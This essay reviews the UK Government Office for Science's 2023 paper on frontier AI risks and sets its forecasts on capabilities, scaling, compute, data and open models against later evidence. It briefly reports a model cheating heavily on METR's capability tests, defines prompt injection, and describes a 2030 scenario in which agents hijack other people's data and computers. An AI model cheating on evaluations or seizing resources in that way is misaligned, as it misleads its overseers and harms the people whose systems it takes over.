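# "Future risks of frontier AI" (2023): the UK Government Office for Science on capabilities, uncertainties and risks

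## What the paper is and how it was made

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* is a foresight paper from October 2023 about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the day, what their successors might be able to do, and what could go wrong. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote it for the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the subject, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The paper has 132 numbered paragraphs and includes five scenarios for 2030.

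The Government Office for Science advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, leads it. In a crisis it convenes SAGE, the group of scientists who advise the government's emergency committee. At other times it helps departments plan for an uncertain future. It is administratively part of a ministry but operates independently.

The first of the five objectives in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction of September 2023 was a shared understanding of the risks and of the need to act. Around 100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society would have two days together, so they needed a common text beforehand. The government therefore released a discussion paper with two annexes the week before the summit, and GO-Science's paper was Annex A. The publication page for the UK government's *Frontier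 AI* (2023) gives the date as 25 October. The press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, gives it as Thursday 26 October, the day Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, was to speak on the same theme.

### The companion documents

These documents are easy to confuse, partly because the press release presents them as three parts of one report. The main part is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper on capabilities and risks from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). (DSIT no longer exists, and other departments take over its functions under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026.) The discussion paper explains how the models work, why they were improving, and which background problems, such as the absence of settled safety standards, make many of the risks worse.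 Eight outside reviewers commented on it, including the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio. In the chair's statement after the summit, the UK government called it an initial step towards a common understanding of the risks.

The three headings that people tend to associate with the whole package, societal harms, misuse and loss of control, come from the DSIT discussion paper. The summit guidance had already made misuse and loss of control the focus of the event, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international forums and domestic policy. That choice drew complaints at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* collected several, including one from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London and suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as other possible priorities.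 By late October, societal harms came first in DSIT's list. GO-Science used its own list of eight categories instead, which includes the risk that public worry about AI leads society to miss some of its benefits.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is much shorter and reads like an intelligence assessment. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images and other content, over about eighteen months. It leaves out military uses and groups the risks as digital, political or physical. Its main judgement was that up to 2025 the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones.

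GO-Science names only expert engagement and desk research as sources for the paper, although it thanks officials from GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre. Intelligence assessments were among the sources for Annex B. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) confused the two when it described the GO-Science paper as "based on sources including UK intelligence", which gives the paper's remarks on human extinction an authority they do not have.

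In October 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) promised a fuller account of its scenarios "shortly". That account, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the government published it only in April 2025, as a further annex (Annex C). GO-Science has since revised the scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

### What counts as frontier AI

GO-Science adopted the government's definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed today's most advanced models. This excludes specialised systems, however good they are. The DSIT discussion paper, for example, leaves out AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The definition is also relative, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI when more advanced models appear.

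GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, qualified as frontier AI in October of that year, but a new model that only equalled it would not qualify now. Estimates cited in the 2026 scenarios report give a sense of how much models have improved. They come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and track the length of software task that frontier models can finish unaided about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

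Critics disliked the term "frontier AI" from the start. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI coined it in a July 2023 white paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded that month by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then used it for models that exceed the best existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of governance.

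The government's phrase "match or exceed" answers half of Strait's objection, because it includes the best current models in the definition. The other half still holds, because a model drops out of the category once newer ones overtake it, even though it keeps its abilities and people can still do any harm those abilities allow.

GO-Science did not apply the definition of frontier AI consistently. In the opening pages it equated frontier AI, as of October 2023, with very large neural networks built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Later it wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", which implies that no model yet did.

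Several other terms recur. A foundation model is trained on a very large body of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its output. The DSIT discussion paper explains that language models are trained mostly by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. A cheaper stage called fine-tuning then steers the model towards particular tasks and the behaviour its developer wants.

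Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It accounts for much of the cost of developing a leading model, which DSIT put at tens of millions of pounds in 2023 and expected to reach hundreds of millions or even billions before long.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. GO-Science used the term "open-source" for this. Such a release is permanent, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and withdraw access.

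In the paper's glossary, agency means the ability to carry out, without help, several steps in sequence towards a high-level goal, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine capability at human level or better across most cognitive tasks.

### The experts and the limits of the evidence

GO-Science did its research between April and September 2023. Its staff read the literature and consulted more than 50 experts, whom they thank for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines". More than 30 experts from industry and academia contributed to the scenarios. According to the 2024 scenarios report, over 70 experts contributed across both publications, and the work on the scenarios was done quickly because of the summit and may have missed evidence or points of view.

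The acknowledgements name fifty people with a wide range of opinions. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg helped found Google DeepMind, which set out to build AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, had spent much of 2023 warning that they might threaten humanity, and Connor Leahy of the start-up Conjecture was issuing similar warnings in starker terms. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor and Stilgoe, the critic of the summit's scope, were publicly sceptical of such warnings. Officials from eighteen public bodies, including the Treasury and the Food Standards Agency, also helped.

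Seven of the fifty people listed worked at Google DeepMind, compared with one each at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody came from Meta, although GO-Science singled it out as the company with the resources to keep releasing large open models.

None of the individuals or organisations that contributed endorsed the text, and a disclaimer separates its views from theirs. GO-Science did not attribute opinions by name. Readers learn that "several at Frontier laboratories" thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years while other experts ruled it out, but not who they were or how many. GO-Science did not claim that its sample was representative. It also warned that commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures say, in private as well as in public, but it still had to consult them because people inside the laboratories know most about the next generation of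 models.

GO-Science was frank about the paper's written evidence. Many of the 189 references are preprints, papers that researchers post before any journal has reviewed them. Others are company announcements, news stories, and posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people worried about AI debate the subject. GO-Science acknowledged that the behavioural and social sciences, the interplay between public trust and deployment, and knock-on effects such as energy use all deserved more room. It left the details of present-day harms and of AI's benefits to other reports, although many of the experts "were at pains" to bring up the benefits.

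"Future risks of frontier AI" is labelled "Not a statement of government policy" at the top. It gave delegates at Bletchley examples of what governments could do, such as requiring companies to report when they train very large models, but GO-Science made no recommendations.

### The probability yardstick

Many of the paper's judgements concern likelihood. After the last numbered paragraph, GO-Science printed the probability yardstick, the scale that British intelligence analysts use so that a word such as "unlikely" means the same thing to writer and reader.

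| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The scale has gaps between its probability bands, so no phrase covers a probability such as 7% or 22%. Annex B includes the same scale and uses its terms throughout.

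Readers have to guess which of the paper's phrases follow the yardstick. Some sentences look like formal assessments. For example, GO-Science calls it "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable over the next few years, provided their creators keep getting the data, compute, money and skills they need. Elsewhere it reports the views of people who may never have seen the yardstick.

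The ambiguity matters most for existential threats, which GO-Science took to mean human extinction or the collapse of society. In the summary, many experts consider this "highly unlikely", which on the yardstick would be a probability of 10% to 20% and still worrying. The body of the paper gives the same view as "very low likelihood". That phrase is not on the yardstick, most readers would put it closer to "remote chance", and GO-Science never said which it meant.

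### Risk with or without AGI

GO-Science's central claim is that the risk from a model depends on what it can do and how people use it, regardless of the range of tasks on which it matches a human. Much of the debate about dangerous AI in 2023 was about whether and when AGI would arrive, and GO-Science thought this might not be a productive focus.

Experts define AGI in different ways, so they would probably disagree about whether a given system qualified. More importantly, a future model that far surpassed people at some tasks but lagged behind them at others could be dangerous even though few would call it AGI. The risk also depends on who has access to the model, which other systems it connects to, and whether safeguards work. GO-Science argued that a new kind of harm would occur only if a model had the capability to cause it and the strategies for managing that capability also failed.

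GO-Science organised the paper around capabilities, but how general a system is may matter somewhat more than that suggests. It observed that the more general a system becomes, the harder it is to test against every possible use before release. If two models are equally good at breaking into computers, the more general one could have more untested uses, and so more ways to behave that its developers didn't expect. This concern is still broadly compatible with the paper's focus on capabilities, because it is a matter of degree, with no threshold at which a system becomes AGI and the danger begins.

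## What frontier AI could do, and whether scaling would be enough

GO-Science linked a model's risks to its capabilities, so it had to establish what the models of 2023 could do. Its paper covers ten areas that experts considered most relevant to risk. Nine are skills, and the tenth, trustworthy AI, is a set of practices for building and checking models. GO-Science included trustworthy AI because people's trust in a model partly determines how they use it.

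| Area | What models could do in 2023 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Content creation | Produce text, code, images and video | Regular errors, which the models could not check |
| Computer vision | Label images and answer questions about them | Errors like those in text |
| Planning and reasoning | Pass demanding exams and outline plans | Failures on simple problems |
| Theory of mind (inferring what others think) | Give a limited appearance of it | No strong evidence of a reliable skill |
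| Memory | Use material in the prompt or a linked databank | No learning from use, and lower accuracy with very long prompts |
| Mathematics | Solve some simple and some complex problems | Occasional failures on very easy ones |
| Physical world | Answer some questions about objects, such as how to stack them | Little training on video and similar data |
| Robotics | Turn plain-language instructions into robot actions | High cost, delays and trouble with changing surroundings |
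| Autonomous agents | Split a goal into steps and attempt them | Getting stuck in loops |
| Trustworthy AI | Come with published test results and safety measures | Little outside review |

Many of the errors arose because a language model generates a likely sequence of words, with some randomness added, and is not trained to check facts. GO-Science was unsure whether developers could fully solve this problem without changing the models' basic design. Models made similar mistakes with images. GPT-4 recognised a photograph of a death cap mushroom but mistook the chemical structure of xylazine, a veterinary sedative, for that of vitamin B1.

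Developers mainly cited exam results as evidence that their models could reason. The models had done well on the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers, the Graduate Record Exam for postgraduate applicants, and MBA exams. Yet language models often failed at relatively simple problems. They were better at outlining a plan than at filling in the details, and they improved when a user challenged their first attempt.

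Results in mathematics were just as uneven. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 scored above 85% on a large set of problems for young children. At its launch, GPT-4 ranked in the top 11% on the SAT Math test, which American students take for university admission, but in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, a school competition with harder problems. Extra training on numerical examples helped, as did connecting a model to a calculator.

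Agents were the least developed of the three. AutoGPT, the best-known example, used a language model to break a goal into smaller tasks, then tried to complete them with tools from the internet. One unverified blog post described it building an app, from choosing the software to testing the code, by asking and answering its own questions. Other users found it often got stuck in a loop of questions and answers. It also could not correct itself, so an early mistake could spoil everything that followed.

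GO-Science drew on these weaknesses to list six improvements that more general systems would need: better memory, better planning and reasoning, greater accuracy, more autonomy and agency, a better grasp of the physical world, and some ability to improve themselves after release. Most definitions of AGI would require all six.

### Reasoning or pattern matching

Experts disagreed about what explained the exam results. Some thought that models had begun to reason generally, and that larger models would reason better. They could point to reports of emergence, in which larger models show skills that smaller ones lack and nobody designed. Arithmetic was the usual example. If scale does produce skills in this way, forecasters can predict how much better a larger model will be at familiar tasks, but not which new tasks it will be able to do.

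Sceptics thought the models were mostly matching patterns in their training data. Several studies had found that models did better on a task when the training data contained more relevant information. Exam questions might also have leaked into that data without the developers noticing, so a high score might partly reflect memory. Early experiments suggested that supposedly emergent skills came from memorisation and following instructions in the prompt.

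The sceptics' best evidence was a planning test in which researchers gave the key variables random names. The logic of the problem stayed the same, so a system that reasoned about it should have done as well as before, but the models did worse.

GO-Science replied that the distinction may matter less if a skill carries over to other, less related tasks. A reliable skill, however it was produced, would suggest that existing designs were at least a partial basis for systems able to do many human tasks. This is a sensible way to judge risk, but the sceptics' evidence still matters, because a model that does worse when the names change has a skill that doesn't carry over very well.

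Mathematics has since provided a better test, because the answer to an unsolved problem can't leak. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote about the proof that month in "The Mathocalypse". Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

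Before that proof appeared, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？* that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. That criticism is hard to apply to the October proof, because leaked answers cannot explain it and it counts as "pattern matching" only if that term means something much broader than it did in 2023. The proof does not mean that models reason well about everything, and the Government Office for Science still described progress as "jagged" in its 2026 scenarios report.

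### Scaling or new methods

Experts also disagreed about how to get from these models to AGI. Over the previous decade, larger models trained with more compute had done better on tests, and they had improved regularly enough that researchers described the trend with "scaling laws". Some experts expected more compute, data and money to keep producing new capabilities with the existing architecture. The laboratories were acting on this view, and GO-Science expected their next models to use about ten times as much compute.

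Others thought that scaling would reach its limits and that further progress would need significant advances in architecture, algorithms and hardware. Memory is the clearest example of such a limit, because a deployed model did not update itself when people used it, and making it larger would not change that.

GO-Science listed four things that could halt the existing approach:

- a shortage of compute, even at the leading laboratories
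- a plateau in the scaling laws
- a shortage of high-quality training data
- slower or lower adoption than expected

Only a plateau would show that scaling itself had stopped working. The other obstacles would leave developers without the means to continue scaling, or without customers to pay for it.

The experts' dates for a first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the estimated date by which human-level AI was 50% likely had ranged from 2040 to 2068. Those surveys used different questions and definitions, and some had small or unrepresentative samples, so the range is only a rough guide. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents still thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

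### Commercial interest as a reason for doubt

GO-Science's warning about industry figures applied especially to AGI, because many of the experts who thought it was near had a commercial interest in it. If people believe a model is powerful, its developer can more easily attract investors and users, and the users' data helps improve the next model. Independent experts generally could not inspect the models' inner workings to check such claims.

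The warning is still relevant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) rejects that claim. The linguist Emily Bender sees salesmanship in the term "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that John McCarthy coined it for a 1950s grant proposal because he needed a label that would tie together several unrelated problems and appeal to a funder.

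But a person's stake in a claim is only a reason to check it, and doesn't refute it. Some checks have supported such claims and others have not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI might be better than nearly everyone at nearly every task soon after 2027. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

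However, some forecasters who don't sell AI models have been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the non-profit whose estimates of task length appear in the 2026 scenarios report. In January 2026 she guessed that task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

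Companies sometimes publish evidence that makes their models look worse. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on work its own employees gave them than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is a bigger problem when a company decides what outsiders can see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of what supports METR's conclusions.

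### METR's time horizons

METR's measure is the best-known record of how far agents have come since AutoGPT. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

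P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do all intellectual work that takes a person two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

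The 2026 scenarios report tracks the rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours only up to February 2026. METR's newest results came out on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents further evidence from its tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

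These figures are imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 12-hour estimate. It puts the same model's 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes. METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Its new set includes longer ones, but most of the human times are estimates.

Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

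The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon on any given date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Some doublings can be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early part of the rise from 4 minutes probably exaggerates progress, but this does not account for the later growth from half an hour to many hours.

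Real work is a harder test because much of it depends on context that METR's tasks leave out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. According to his figures, as reported by Faisal, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

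METR's staff found a similar weakness when they asked models to design new tests of AI. None of the designs was useful to them. But the models are improving at this too. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and other newer models were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Which of the six gaps have closed

Autonomy and agency have improved the most. In 2023 AutoGPT often got stuck on its own questions, whereas agents now complete software tasks that would take a person days. Planning and reasoning have improved nearly as much on problems with a clear right answer. They have also improved on tasks that depend on judgement, such as deciding what is worth testing, but still fall short there.

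Accuracy remains a problem. The difference between 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80% matters a great deal to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

The evidence on memory is weaker. In 2023 GPT-4 could take in about 24,000 words at a time and Anthropic's Claude about 75,000, but neither could learn from the exchange, an ability researchers call continual learning. METR's tasks cannot show whether models have since gained it, because each task comes with everything needed to complete it. METR compares its agents to a new hire or freelance contractor who does not know the project. A high time horizon does not show that a model can learn what an employee would from working on the project for a year.

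Software tasks and mathematical proofs also cannot show whether models understand the physical world well enough to control robots in changing surroundings. The 2026 scenarios report defines its three paths for AI progress by performance on cognitive tasks, so that comparison does not cover robotics either.

Self-improvement after release also remains unproven. The METR study at Anthropic was about AI speeding up the development of new models, not about a released model improving itself.

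Much of the recent progress came from a change in training that neither side of the scaling dispute had quite described. Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. The model learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts, which takes more compute both during training and each time the model runs.

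The improvement has been greatest where this method works best. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Larger training runs alone had smaller effects. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), several runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps by August 2025, although METR's doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135.

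Supporters of scaling can fairly say that compute still drives progress, because reasoning models need a lot of it and build on earlier large networks. Their opponents were right that developers would need new methods, but the method that helped most was a way of training existing models and did not require a new architecture. This method is much harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly tell whether the model chose well.

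## Compute, data, open models and the other uncertainties

GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* compares two possible worlds to show how much the harm a model does depends on its circumstances. In one, countries cooperate closely and a few companies keep tight control of very capable models. In the other, countries are divided and there are many weaker models that anyone can download. The divided world has less capable AI, but it is not obviously safer, because more people could misuse the models and fewer governments would be working together to stop them.

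GO-Science therefore asked experts which factors would do most to shape the future of AI and were also hardest to predict. It started with 27 and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

- capability: how much more models will be able to do, and how soon
- ownership, constraints and access: who builds and controls models, who can use them, and whether chips or data run short
- safety: whether developers can understand and control their models, and whose values they build in
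- level and distribution of use: how much people and businesses use AI, what for, and who misses out
- geopolitical context: whether countries cooperate on AI or compete and come into conflict

Even the level of AI use in 2023 was hard to establish. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, 5% of adults said they used AI a lot, 45% a little and 50% not at all, but GO-Science could not tell what people had counted as using AI. The 2024 scenarios report cites another survey in which only 17% of adults could often or always recognise when they were using it. According to the 2026 scenarios report, about one in four UK firms use AI, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms use it.

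Cooperation has declined in some respects. In 2025 the United States and the UK, which had hosted the first summit, were the only participants that refused to sign that year's joint summit principles.

### Compute

The experts did not expect a shortage of compute to hold back the next generation of frontier models, although the 2024 scenarios report describes chip shortages that were already affecting frontier AI. GO-Science was more worried about later models, because so few companies and places make the chips. Taiwan alone produced 60% of the world's semiconductors and 90% of the most advanced, according to the same report.

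The forecast was right about training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the companies with the largest data centres has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. The Government Office for Science says the performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020, and it expects clusters "up to 20 times" as powerful by 2028. That looks high, since doubling every ten months would give only about an eightfold increase between June 2026 and the end of 2028.

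Finding enough compute to run the models has become a more pressing problem. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens, the words and parts of words that models process and produce, is growing much faster than supply. Reasoning models add to the demand. GO-Science knew in 2023 that AI needed compute for use as well as training, but the experts did not separate the two in their forecast.

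The supply chain is as concentrated as it was. According to the 2026 scenarios report, Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, and Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. The United States, the European Union and China have all invested in making more chips at home, but a conflict over Taiwan could still slow AI development almost everywhere.

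### Data and model collapse

GO-Science cited an estimate that demand for high-quality text would outstrip supply by 2026. It said developers might ease the shortage with photographs, video and other non-language data, which they had barely begun to use, or with computer-generated "synthetic" data, which some were testing. Copyright law could make the shortage worse. Companies were already suing Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI for training models on material from the web, and if courts restricted this, perhaps only the largest developers could afford good data.

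The Government Office for Science wrote in 2026 that public text written by people may run out before 2030, which is later than the original estimate of 2026. This does not show that the original estimate was wrong, because it was for high-quality text and the new one is for all public human text. The training sets of frontier language models grow by a factor of 2.7 each year.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open models used 20 times as much data per parameter as is optimal under the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws. Those laws give the ratio of data to parameters that produces the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers exceed this ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

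Training on problems with checkable answers needs less human text, so human text has become less of a bottleneck. GO-Science is unsure whether running out of public text would stop further scaling. Specialist data, for example from healthcare and science, may be scarcer. In the most extreme of the 2026 scenarios, companies pay people to record their screens while doing tasks that are still difficult for AI.

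The other worry about data in 2023 was "model collapse", in which AI-generated text spreads across the internet and later models train on it, learn its mistakes and perform worse. Synthetic data is also AI-generated, so using it to remedy a data shortage could cause the same decline. The risk depends largely on whether someone selects the data. A developer who generates a million solutions to mathematical problems can have a computer discard the wrong ones, but nobody can check the whole internet.

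Leading models have continued to improve, which shows that any such damage has been smaller than the gains from other sources. This is weaker evidence for subjects in which a computer cannot check the answers. GO-Science left model collapse out of its discussion of data in 2026 and did not explain why.

### Open and closed models

One argument for open models is that many more people can inspect them and find biases and faults. Users can also adapt them to their own needs, and open models reduce the power of a few large companies. This concentration of power was a concern in 2023. According to the 2024 scenarios report, five technology companies bought 76 AI start-ups between 2010 and 2021.

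The case for closed models is that they give criminals fewer opportunities, because the developer controls access, and leave regulators with fewer organisations to deal with. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. But if most of the economy relies on two or three closed models, a single flaw affects everyone who uses them. GO-Science gave the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also warned that the owners of a few dominant models might gain too much influence over their regulators.

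Open models are popular. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the website Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 models that generate text. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Studies of open models' economic benefits are still scarce, so it is less clear how much good they do.

In 2023, most experts thought open models would not catch up with the leading laboratories' models. Training was becoming more expensive, and universities and volunteers could not afford it. Even running or fine-tuning an existing open model took more compute than an average academic group had. A leaked memo from May 2023, supposedly by a senior engineer at Google DeepMind, argued that open models were catching up quickly, but nobody had verified it.

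Researchers can now measure the lag by working out how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, compared the hacking and other cyber skills of open-weight and closed models.

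| Date | Skills compared | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Various tasks | 5–22 months | Epoch AI, cited in *Beyond the Binary* |
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AI Security Institute, cited in Semafor |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General | 93 days | Raschka |

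The 2026 scenarios report uses the three-month figure, which Epoch AI had replaced with four months in late May. Raschka's 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. These figures compare only public models, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

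The experts were right that open models would stay behind closed ones. But their reasons implied that the leading laboratories would pull further ahead, whereas the gap on general tests is much smaller than it was in 2024. The Government Office for Science observed that a three-month gap still matters in a race between developers but is "almost nothing" for adoption across society. A gap this short matters for preventing misuse because a dangerous skill in a closed model may be available to download, without reliable safeguards, within a few months.

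Test scores may also miss a change in how useful open models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of tests can compare models from different years, because each test suits the models of its time. They think that nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

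The experts' argument about money still applies to universities and volunteers, but open models kept up because wealthy companies released them. GO-Science had foreseen that Meta might release open models, but Meta did not publish the parameters of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. The best American open model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure.

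GO-Science's bigger omission in 2023 was China. It listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as leading developers, and Amazon and Apple as possible newcomers, all of which are American companies or belong to one. By 2026 its list included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and it described China as the leader in open-weight systems. GO-Science had allowed for this route in 2023, when it wrote that methods needing much less compute could change who was able to compete. DeepSeek trained its January 2025 system at a fraction of the cost of Western ones.

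It is unclear whether Chinese developers can stay this close. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they may fall up to nine months behind. American export controls limit their access to chips, and there is a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the United States' frontier-model strategy could nevertheless be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

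### From uncertainties to scenarios

GO-Science used the five uncertainties to build scenarios for 2030. For each uncertainty, it described two plausible extremes, such as tightly controlled access and open access, which gave 32 possible combinations. Staff then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations containing outcomes that did not make sense together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting.

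GO-Science called the extremes "unrealistically binary" and restored some detail when it wrote the scenarios. The 2024 scenarios report scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every axis.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Powerful open-source agents cause accidents and attacks, but also speed up science | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
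| AI disrupts the workforce | Large companies' specialised systems replace workers, and the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, fuel crime | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches what it calls AGI, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress is slow, investors leave and most people are indifferent | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

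"Unpredictable advanced AI" was the hardest of these scenarios to make plausible. The experts thought very capable AI fitted best with controlled access, because it would probably need compute that only large companies could afford. GO-Science therefore added a technical breakthrough that lets outsiders get ahead. In the scenario, open-source developers in the late 2020s combine several AI systems and ordinary software tools into agents that plan their own work and learn new skills. The agents put their goals before everything else, and sometimes hijack other people's data and computers to achieve them.

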